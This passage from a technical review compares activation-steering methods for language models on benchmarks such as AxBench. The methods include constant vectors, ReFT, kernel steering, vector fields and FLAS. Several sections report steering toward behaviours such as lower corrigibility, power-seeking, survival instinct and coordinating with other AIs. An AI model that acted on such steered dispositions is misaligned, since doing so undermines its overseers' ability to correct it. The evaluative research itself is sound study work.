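In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many steering methods on two Gemma models, using the same 500 concepts per layer. Each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came with 144 training examples. Half were answers that GPT-4o mini had written to include the concept, and half were the Gemma model's ordinary answers. The steered model then answered everyday instructions in up to 128 tokens.

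A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three is zero, so steering gets no credit for an answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the question or is incoherent. An answer with no zeros gets at least 1, so an average of 0.24 means that at most 24% of the answers had no zeros.

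| Method | Gemma 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
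| Probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Supervised vector | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

LoRA is a common form of finetuning that trains a low-rank change to the model's weights. All the methods below it in the table steer with a constant vector, including ReFT-r1, despite its full name, "rank-1 representation finetuning". ReFT-r1 trains one vector $w$ to detect the concept through its dot product with the hidden states, and to make the example answers more probable when added to those states. In the test, Wu and colleagues add $\alpha w$ to every state, as they do with the difference in means.

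The two methods therefore use the same kind of intervention, at the same layer, with the same number of parameters. For both, the researchers used half the instructions to pick the best of 14 strengths for each concept, then tested that strength on the other half. Training more than doubled the average score, from 0.24 to 0.54, without adding a matrix. The training data costs less than one cent per concept.

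ReFT-r1's trained vector steered better than the difference in means and the probe, scoring 0.54 against 0.24 and 0.10, but it detected concepts about equally well. All three ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time.

Training doesn't guarantee a good vector. The supervised vector in the last row is also trained to maximise the probability of the example answers, but it came last. This may be because training adds the vector at strength 1, while the test multiplies it by the chosen factor and by the concept's highest detection score. ReFT-r1, by contrast, already scales its vector by the detection scores during training.

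LoReFT scored 0.20 higher than ReFT-r1 on average, less than the 0.30 that ReFT-r1 gained over the difference in means. LoReFT's lead over ReFT-r1 ranges from 0.07 at the smaller model's earlier layer to 0.36 at the larger model's later layer. Some of this lead may come from LoReFT having more parameters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes rank-4 LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench. For a state of 4,096 numbers, a rank-4 map has 32,772 parameters, about eight times as many as a vector.

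We can't remove this difference by giving the constant vector more parameters, because eight constant vectors added at the same place sum to a single vector. We can only restrict the matrix. This is easy with ReFT-r1, whose single vector $w$ already detects the concept. Adding $w$ in proportion to each token's detection score would make the strength depend on the token without extra parameters. *AxBench* doesn't include this version, although it would be a clean test of whether the strength should vary.

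Later work on the benchmark suggests that even training on outputs may be unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA's score when a supervised procedure selects and labels their features, up from about a quarter of LoRA's score in the original test. Because the procedure also changes the labels, part of the gain may come from descriptions that match the features better.

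In *AxBench*, relevance to the instruction falls as steering strength rises for every method, including ReFT-r1. Training does not remove this trade-off, but the trained vector gets more of the concept into the text for the same loss of relevance.

### Training a vector and a matrix at the same place

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* includes the most direct comparison. The researchers trained a single vector for each layer, and separately a rank-1 matrix for each layer, both acting on the residual stream after the whole block. They measured accuracy on six sets of questions, including yes-or-no questions, school mathematics and a long-context task. The table averages the six scores and adds a rank-8 LoReFT map, also at every layer:

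| Model | Full finetuning | Trained vector | Rank-1 matrix | LoReFT, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 56.9 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 1B | 50.8 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 4B | 73.6 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| Llama 8B | 69.6 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

The rank-1 matrix did slightly worse than the vector in the smaller Llama model and 0.5 to 3.1 points better in the other three models. About half of the largest gain, which was in Gemma, comes from the yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 74.2% to 83.1%. The matrix has about twice as many parameters as the vector, so some of the gain may come from the extra parameters rather than from letting the strength vary.

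A rank-8 matrix in the same place, which can also vary the direction, added another 0.9 to 2.6 points in the three smaller models and came within a point of full finetuning. This is evidence that varying the direction helps, but the rank-8 matrix also has eight times as many parameters as the rank-1.

The last column shows that comparing a vector with a matrix can be misleading when other details differ. The trained vector beat LoReFT in all four models with less than a tenth of the parameters. The rank-8 matrix that nearly matched full finetuning had as many parameters as LoReFT, so its size alone doesn't explain its success. It also dropped LoReFT's constraint on the rows.

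These tests measure the accuracy of answers, so they don't show whether the vector harms longer text. The researchers also trained their matrices on open-ended instructions and with reinforcement learning, but didn't report how a single vector performed in either case.

### When a constant shift can replace a weight change

Finetuning changes a model's weights, which changes its hidden states. Adding the difference between the finetuned and original hidden states at each token would imitate finetuning exactly. A constant vector can do this only if the difference is the same for every token.

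Consider a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix. If finetuning changes that matrix by $\Delta W$, the output changes by $\Delta W x$, which depends on $x$. The best constant stand-in is the average change, $\Delta W \bar x$, and the mean squared error it leaves is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta W(x - \bar x)\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^{\top})$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. The constant works well if $\Delta W$ responds mainly to what the inputs have in common, and badly if it responds to their differences.

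For example, suppose the inputs have mean (10, 0) and variance 1 in each coordinate. A weight change that adds $x_1u$ to the output, for some vector $u$ of length 1, adds about $10u$ every time. Replacing it with $10u$ leaves about 1% of the squared change unexplained. A weight change that adds $x_2u$ averages to zero, so the best constant vector is zero and explains none of the squared change.

Hidden states probably share a large common component. If they do, a rank-1 matrix can use that component to act almost like a constant vector. This may be one reason the trained vector and the rank-1 matrix scored so similarly.

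*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works out the change for the feed-forward part of modern models, which computes

$$W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number. Small changes to the three matrices change the output by approximately

$$\Delta W_d\,m + W_d\bigl[(\phi'(W_g h)\odot W_u h)\odot(\Delta W_g h) + \phi(W_g h)\odot(\Delta W_u h)\bigr]$$

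Every term depends on $h$. Shifting the input by $\Delta h$ instead gives a bracket of the same form, with $W_g\Delta h$ and $W_u\Delta h$ in place of $\Delta W_g h$ and $\Delta W_u h$, but no term corresponding to the first, $\Delta W_d\,m$. A shift applied after the feed-forward part can supply that term, which is one argument for steering there. The equivalence holds only for small changes, and it allows the shift to depend on the state, so it gives no reason to expect a constant shift to be enough.

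Steering after the block and editing the weights inside it can express different functions, but combining them added little. When the two kinds of update were constrained to be orthogonal to each other, joint training beat both LoRA and the steering matrix in four of nine tests, by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from finetuned weights and derive constant vectors from them. Suppose that we have several LoRA updates, called adapters, one for each behaviour, and apply them with strengths $s$. For an input state $x$, the layer's output is approximately

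$$h'(x, s) \approx h(x) + J(x)\,s$$

Each column of $J(x)$ is the shift that one adapter begins to cause as its strength increases from zero. The columns depend on $x$, so Kunda and colleagues average each column over $M$ sample states. Each column of the resulting matrix $A$ is a constant steering vector for one behaviour. The average is the best constant in the least-squares sense, for the same reason that Im and Li give for the mean difference.

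Their bounds identify two sources of error. The first is curvature: the true shift isn't exactly proportional to the strength, and the error from this grows at most with the square of $s$. The second comes from averaging:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert J(x_m) - A\rVert^2 \le \frac{L^2Q^2}{2}$$

Here $L$ is the largest distance between two sample states, and $Q$ bounds how quickly $J$ changes with the state. A constant vector is therefore a good substitute if the shift is nearly proportional to the strength and nearly the same for every input.

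Weaker steering helps only with the first condition. In the single layer above, the shift is exactly proportional to the strength, so there is no curvature error. Halving the strength halves both the wanted shift and the averaging error, so the constant vector still misses the same share of the change.

### Keeping only the constant part of a trained update

Kunda and colleagues tested their vectors on three styles: answering through an elaborate analogy, answering in bullet points, and using archaic, exaggerated language. They trained an adapter for each style and steered towards every combination of the three. Classifiers then checked whether each requested style appeared. The table gives the average success rate in per cent. The first three methods act at a single layer, and the last column adds the adapters to the weights directly:

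| Model | Difference in means | Linear-AcT | Vectors from adapters, one layer | Vectors from adapters, all layers | Adapters in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 24.5 | 25.4 | 55.4 | 76.4 | 89.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 34.3 | 40.7 | 32.6 | 76.7 |
| Gemma E2B | 26.2 | 31.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 68.5 |

At one layer, constant vectors derived from finetuning beat Linear-AcT, an affine map that doesn't use finetuning, in every model. The lead was large in Qwen but only half a point in Gemma. Linear-AcT beat the difference in means by 1 to 5 points. As in *AxBench*, how the researchers obtained the vector mattered more than whether the intervention had a matrix. But the classifiers measure only style, so some answers counted as successes may be poor.

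The last two columns start from the same adapters, but only the last column keeps the part of the change that depends on the state. Reducing the adapters to constant vectors lowered performance by 13 points in Qwen, 44 in Mistral and 35 in Gemma. In Mistral, analogies fell from 77.5% to 0.3%, while bullet points fell from 91.2% to 64.1%. In Qwen, constant vectors kept most of the analogies (69.8%, compared with 82.8% for the adapters), so the Mistral results don't establish that a formatting habit generally needs only a constant vector while an extended analogy needs a different one at each token.

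This comparison probably exaggerates the value of state dependence. The vectors lose accuracy from curvature as well as from averaging, and Kunda and colleagues averaged over user prompts, whose hidden states may differ from those of the answers. Computing $J(x)$ separately for each state would remove the averaging error, so the remaining error would come from curvature.

They also tried to reduce both errors at the source by adding trained correction terms to the combined adapters. This improved the all-layer vectors by 4.8 points in Qwen, 2.8 in Mistral and 0.6 in Gemma. But the adapters in the weights also improved, by 3.0, 2.2 and 0 points, so most of the gain in Qwen and Mistral may come from better adapters rather than from constant vectors imitating them more closely.

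The vectors in this test are also averages of derivatives and were not trained to produce the styles. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* trained its vectors directly and came within 1.4 to 4.7 points of full finetuning, though on very different tasks. Training one vector per layer on the style examples would show how much of the loss in Mistral and Gemma a constant vector can recover. Replacing a trained matrix's shift with its average, as Zhu and Khalili did with their quadratic probe, would then show how much of the matrix's remaining lead over the vector comes from responding to the state.

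## Directions computed afresh from each hidden state

A quadratic probe is the most flexible probe whose gradient gives an affine map, and some researchers think it isn't flexible enough. For example, no affine map could give the earlier groups at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 0) the changes they needed, which were (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 3).

Supporters of nonlinear steering cite evidence that models represent some concepts along curves. If so, the direction that strengthens such a concept would depend on the hidden state, so their methods compute a direction for each hidden state as the model runs.

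### A test with nearest neighbours

Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, began with a simple way to compute a direction from each hidden state. They stored the hidden states of answers that showed a behaviour, then pushed each new state towards the average of its 64 nearest stored states. They compared this with Contrastive Activation Addition at layer 15 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They used pushes of equal length for both methods, because a flexible method can otherwise do better just by pushing harder.

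Directions computed from each hidden state's neighbours raised accuracy on two-option questions about corrigibility and coordinating with other AIs more than the constant vector of the same length did. Neither method worked for narcissism.

Li and colleagues chose the first two behaviours because constant vectors already steer them well. On the one behaviour where the constant vector failed, the local direction failed too, so the test doesn't show that local directions fix such failures. The two methods also differ in more than locality. If the local method averaged all the stored states instead of the nearest 64, it would push every state toward the same point, so the direction would still vary with the starting state. Repeating the test with that average would show how much using only the nearest states adds.

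### Kernels

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, replace the hard cut-off at 64 neighbours with a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that measures how similar two states are. (Abdullaev is also the first author of the work on CHaRS.) With source states $a_i$ and target states $b_j$, they define the score

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} k(h, b_j) - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} k(h, a_i)$$

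and move each state along the gradient, rescaled to a chosen length. The choice of kernel determines the kind of intervention:

| Kernel $k(h, y)$ | Gradient of the score before rescaling | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| $h^{\top}y$ | $\mu_B - \mu_A$ | Difference in means |
| $(h^{\top}y + c)^2$ | $2(M_B - M_A)h + 2c(\mu_B - \mu_A)$ | Affine map |
| $\exp\bigl(-\lVert h-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\bigr)$ | Pull towards nearby targets, push away from nearby sources | Nonlinear |

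Here $\mu$ is a mean and $M$ is the average of $yy^{\top}$ over a set of states. The second row gives the same form of map as a quadratic probe, without training one. (Rescaling the push makes that map nonlinear too.)

The Gaussian kernel in the last row is the default. Its gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} k(h,b_j)(b_j-h) - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} k(h,a_i)(a_i-h)\right]$$

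It solves the example with three groups. With $\sigma = 3$ and a push of length $\sqrt{10}$, the length each group needs, every group lands within 0.1 of its target.

How much the direction varies with $h$ depends on the width $\sigma$. If all the stored states are about equally far from $h$, the kernel values are all about the same number $w$, the terms in $h$ cancel, and the gradient becomes roughly $(w/\sigma^2)(\mu_B - \mu_A)$, a multiple of the difference in means. Distances between points in high-dimensional spaces are often similar, and Abdullaev and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance, so in practice the method may be closer to a constant vector than it looks. Makarov found that CHaRS behaves this way at its default settings.

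Tests of the method used two-option questions and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a system prompt that discouraged each behaviour. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows the behaviour. The last column uses an approximation based on 64 randomly chosen reference states.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Constant vector | Gaussian kernel | Approximate kernel |
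|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.1 | 33.8 | 43.5 | 51.8 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
| Short-sightedness | 1.3 | 49.6 | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| Coordinating with AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Survival instinct | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Sycophancy | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 53.2 |

The kernel beat the constant vector by about 10 points on three behaviours and barely differed from it on the others. But each test used only 50 questions, and on corrigibility the approximation's lead over the exact kernel was almost as large as the exact kernel's lead over the constant vector. Many of these averages are also close to 50%, the score a model would get by always choosing the same letter. On refusal, the kernel method did better than the constant vector in two models and tied with it in a third.

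### Following a small neural network

After the neighbour test, Li and colleagues trained a probe to supply the directions. Their full method, Steering Vector Fields, works as follows:

1. Append the wanted and the unwanted response to each training question and record the last token's hidden state at ten layers.
2. Rescale each state to a standard length and project it onto 64 numbers with a trained matrix that all the layers share. Then apply a scale and a shift that depend on the layer.
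3. Train one small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 64 units, to score wanted responses above unwanted ones at every layer.
4. At run time, compute the gradient of this score with respect to the hidden state, multiply it by $\alpha$ and add it to the state. In Llama this happens at layers 15 to 18.
5. Recompute the direction every $K$ tokens. The main experiments use $K = 1$.

Because of the rescaling in step 2, the score ignores the length of the state, so the push is always at right angles to the state. If we set the rescaling aside, the gradient at each layer is a sum over the network's 64 hidden units:

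$$v(h) = \sum_{m=1}^{64} g_m(h)\,d_m$$

The vectors $d_m$ are fixed and only their weights $g_m(h)$ depend on the state. This is the same form as the gated vectors in MAT-Steer, with 64 vectors for one concept.

The main test covered seven behaviours, including seeking wealth, seeking power and narcissism. The table gives results for Llama 2. The second column is accuracy on two-option questions, and the third is the share of questions on which steering increased the target answer's lead. The last column gives GPT-4.1's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how strongly open-ended answers showed the intended behaviour, on a somewhat different set of tasks. BiPO is a single constant vector trained on preferred and rejected answers, and RED trains one scale and one shift per coordinate.

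| Method | Accuracy | Lead increased | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52.0% | – | 2.20 |
| Difference in means, several layers | 64.3% | 54.4% | 2.30 |
| BiPO, one layer | 59.9% | 62.9% | 2.82 |
| RED, every layer | 74.2% | 60.0% | 2.46 |
| Vector field, one layer | 68.4% | 62.9% | 2.36 |
| Separate vector fields, several layers | 71.6% | 64.4% | 2.44 |
| Shared vector field, several layers | 87.2% | 82.2% | 2.86 |

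On multiple choice, the shared field is far ahead. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it also scored 85.1%, against 69.6% for RED. Only part of this lead comes from letting the direction depend on the state. Replacing constant vectors at several layers with separately trained fields at the same layers raises accuracy by about 7 points, and training one field for all the layers adds another 16. On narcissism, only the shared field worked, reaching 90.2%, while the constant vectors and the separate fields both stayed at 50.2%.

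The right comparison would be a constant vector for each layer, trained jointly in the same way. The closest test replaced the neural network with a linear score, which gives a nearly constant direction at each layer. Accuracy on three behaviours fell from 88.5% to 51.0%, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that nonlinearity is important. However, ordinary difference-in-means vectors reached about 70% on the same behaviours at the same layers, so a constant direction can do better than the linear version did. In open answers on another three tasks, the linear version scored 1.58, far below the unsteered model's 2.51. It probably failed for some reason other than its nearly constant direction.

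A low figure in the third column may mean that steering removed a bias, not that it failed. On questions about interest in science, RED raised accuracy from 48.2% to 98.6% but increased the target answer's lead on only 49.8% of them. This can happen if the unsteered model nearly always chooses the same letter. Steering then corrects the questions where that letter is wrong and, where it is right, reduces its lead without reversing it.

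Multiple choice may suit a nonlinear probe unusually well. If the recorded state belongs to an answer letter, the probe has to judge whether that letter matches the correct answer. Lee and Kondor's linear probe detected matches no better than chance, while their quadratic probe was always right. Open answers don't require this matching, which may be one reason the field's lead almost vanishes there.

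### Open answers

BiPO, a trained constant vector, nearly tied with the shared field on open answers, scoring 2.82 against 2.86 in Llama and 3.10 against 3.11 in Qwen. It did better on five of the nine Llama tasks. At a single layer, BiPO clearly beat the vector field, 2.82 to 2.36. So the direction doesn't have to vary with the hidden state for steering to work well on these tasks.

The vector field did have fewer side effects than BiPO. On 100 ordinary factual questions, steering towards wealth with BiPO put irrelevant remarks about wealth into 24% of answers, while the vector field caused none. For example, when asked how many episodes *Dragon Ball Z* has, the model steered with BiPO went on to discuss its return on investment. This is good evidence that the vector field reduces one kind of semantic drift, although a gate on BiPO's vector might do the same. The comparison also did not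 include the difference-in-means vector.

BiPO also generalised worse. The training data for hallucination contained many questions with false premises. When Li and colleagues corrected the premises, steering with BiPO to reduce hallucination made the model deny true statements, including that the European Union is mainly in Europe. The model's hallucination score was 1.50 without steering, rose to 1.90 with BiPO, and fell to 1.34 with the vector field.

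The refresh test bears more directly on long text. Steering still acted at every token, but the direction was allowed to go out of date:

| Behaviour | Unsteered | New direction every 4 tokens | Every 2 tokens | Every token | BiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeking | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.12 | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| Power-seeking | 1.42 | 2.08 | 2.32 | 2.36 | 2.02 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 2.64 | 2.80 |
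| Short-sightedness | 2.74 | 2.86 | 3.17 | 3.30 | 3.04 |

Each direction the field computes evidently suits its own token, and it loses much of its effect within four tokens. But a direction computed for one state is a poor choice of constant vector. On corrigibility, reusing a direction for four tokens left almost no effect, while BiPO's constant vector worked better than the field at its best. The test shows that this method needs fresh directions, but other methods may not.

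The field also offers a way to steer towards several concepts at once. If the concepts have scores $f_i$, the method follows the gradient of a smooth version of their minimum, which is

$$\sum_i w_i\nabla f_i(h), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i(h)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j(h)/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$ and scores of 2 and −1, the second concept gets 95% of the weight because the state doesn't yet show it. On three combinations of concepts, average accuracy was 75.8%, 80.6% and 78.4%. RED, an affine map trained on the pooled data, came close with 75.2%, 78.2% and 78.0%.

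### Moving each state in several steps

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, object to two more restrictions. Most methods apply a single step, and most compute it without looking at the other tokens. Their method, FLAS, trains a network $v_\theta$ that reads a written description $c$ of the concept and moves the state in $N$ steps:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \varepsilon\, v_\theta\bigl(h^{(k)},\, k\varepsilon,\, c\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon = T/N$$

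The number $T$ sets the steering strength. If $v_\theta$ always returned the same vector, the result would be a constant steering vector with $\alpha = T$. The network is about the size of one layer of the model. It attends to the description and to earlier tokens, so the change to a token's hidden state depends on the preceding text as well as on the state itself. Jin and colleagues trained the network on answers for about 16,000 concepts, varying $T$ at random so that it would work at many strengths.

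The table shows AxBench scores, which range from 0 to 2. Both the network and HyperSteer can steer towards concepts that were not in their training data. HyperSteer is an earlier method that computes one vector from the description and adds it at every token.

| Method | Gemma 2B, seen | Gemma 2B, unseen | Gemma 9B, seen | Gemma 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
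| ReFT-r1 (constant vector) | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer (one vector for all tokens) | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS has the highest score in every column, and it uses one strength for all concepts, while most earlier methods tuned the strength for each concept. In the larger model, though, it leads prompting by only 0.022 on unseen concepts. These two scores also come from different concepts, because the figures for other methods are from earlier papers and AxBench doesn't publish its list of unseen concepts. The 95% interval for the smaller model's score is about ±0.05. If the larger model's interval is similar, the lead is too small to distinguish FLAS from prompting.

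On seen concepts in the larger model, a single vector for all tokens is enough for most of the gain over ReFT-r1. HyperSteer, which uses one, gains 0.46, and FLAS, which varies the vector between tokens, adds another 0.09. In the smaller model, HyperSteer gains 0.23 and FLAS adds another 0.28, so variation between tokens may matter more there.

Jin and colleagues also removed parts of the method and tested it on unseen concepts in the smaller model:

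| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method, three steps | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No attention to earlier tokens | 0.969 |
| No feed-forward part | 0.955 |
| No penalty for similar pushes across concepts | 0.932 |
| No attention to the description | 0.109 |

Adding steps helps up to about three. With ten steps, the early ones point in quite different directions from the late ones (cosines below 0.25), so the path bends. The next layer receives only the endpoint, so a straight push to the same point would have exactly the same effect. Jin and colleagues suggest that effective steering needs curved paths, but the extra steps may instead help because they give the network more computation to compute the endpoint.

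They also measured how much the total push varies between tokens. The average cosine between the pushes for two tokens in the same text was 0.294, where a constant vector would give 1. They take this as evidence that steering has to vary between tokens, but it only shows that the trained network's pushes do vary. Training rewards the network for making the right answer more probable, not for keeping its pushes alike, so much of the variation could lie in directions that later layers ignore and have no effect on the output.

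Suppose that all the pushes have the same length, and that each is the sum of a shared vector and a remainder at right angles to it and to the other remainders. The cosine between two pushes is then the squared length of the shared vector divided by the squared length of a push. An average cosine of 0.294 would make the shared vector 54% as long as each push, so it could still account for most of the steering effect. The average also includes pairs of one prompt token and one generated token, whose pushes were less alike than those in pairs within either group.

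None of the versions in the table forces every token to receive the same push. The frozen control that Zhu and Khalili used would do this by replacing each push with the average for that concept, and would then test the text again.

Some printed examples show that steering can make an answer worse in ways the scores don't measure, even when the answer incorporates the concept and stays on the question. When the model was steered towards "numerical references" and asked why stars are hard to see in cities, it cited 181,000 artificial lights and \$1,200 in environmental damage. The judge gave that answer full marks for following the instruction.

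### Changing what attention reads

The last method gets state-dependent directions without computing a gradient or a flow. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, train low-rank changes to the four matrices that each attention part uses. The changes are fixed after training, but their effect depends on the text. To decide how much token $i$ reads from token $j$, attention compares a query $q_i$, computed from the first token, with a key $k_j$, computed from the second. Changing the matrices changes that comparison by

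$$\frac{q_i^{\top}\Delta k_j + \Delta q_i^{\top}k_j + \Delta q_i^{\top}\Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. Every term depends on both tokens, so the same edit can shift hidden states in different directions in different texts.

MetaSteer uses one set of changes for every concept, so the concept has to reach the model through its input. It is therefore closer to finetuning a model to follow requests for a concept than to adding a vector for one. On AxBench it beat prompting in all six models, for example by 1.51 to 1.05 in the smaller Gemma model. These figures aren't comparable with those for FLAS because they match the harmonic mean of the three average scores, so an answer that lacks the concept no longer counts as zero. In the same Gemma model, the score for following the instruction fell from 1.77 to 1.47. The main results don't include a constant vector trained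 on the same preferences.

Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer's average shift for each of 150 concepts with the constant vector from Contrastive Activation Addition. The two agreed more for concepts that affect a whole text, such as its language or output format, than for concepts such as how an argument is framed, which require different changes in different places. Jafari and colleagues note that low agreement with this vector doesn't rule out that some other constant direction could capture the concept.

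### What the flexibility costs

Adding a stored vector takes almost no time. On one GPU, FLAS made each generated token take 1.52 times as long in the smaller Gemma model and 1.39 times as long in the larger one. Reading the prompt took about 1.6 times as long in both. HyperSteer makes reading the prompt take more than three times as long, but it doesn't slow the generation that follows. In the smaller model, HyperSteer takes less total time than FLAS after about four generated tokens. Jin and colleagues expect better software to reduce FLAS's slowdown per token to 18–30%.

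A vector field needs much less arithmetic. Projecting a state of 4,096 numbers down to 64 and computing the gradient takes roughly half a million multiplications per layer. Four layers take two million, about 0.03% of what a 7-billion-parameter model does for each token. Li and colleagues still found that the vector field could be slower than their other trained methods, probably because of the overhead of many small operations. MetaSteer's changes are ordinary weight edits, so they add no computation once merged into the model. The other nonlinear methods can't be merged because they aren't affine maps.

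Flexible methods can also overfit. When Sheng and colleagues replaced AlphaSteer's regression with a small neural network, the model refused many more harmless questions. FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts before it beat prompting on unseen ones. However, the vector field generalised better than BiPO's vector despite having more than 60 times as many parameters. Its probe learned to classify answers, while BiPO trained on the model's output, and that difference may matter more than the number of parameters.

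A constant vector is also easier to inspect. We can compute which words it makes more likely at the last layer, compare it with other vectors, or subtract it to reverse the effect. A nonlinear method produces a different vector for each hidden state. We can average these vectors, as Jafari and colleagues did, but the average leaves out the variation that is supposed to make the method better.

There is still little evidence on long text. Li and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens, and their judge scored behaviour but not grammar. Jin and colleagues scored fluency, but on answers of at most 256 tokens. By comparison, the *Typhoon* experiment ran for 529 passages. A fair test would generate several thousand tokens with a nonlinear method and with that method's average push at the same length, then score grammar, topic and behaviour separately near the beginning and the end.
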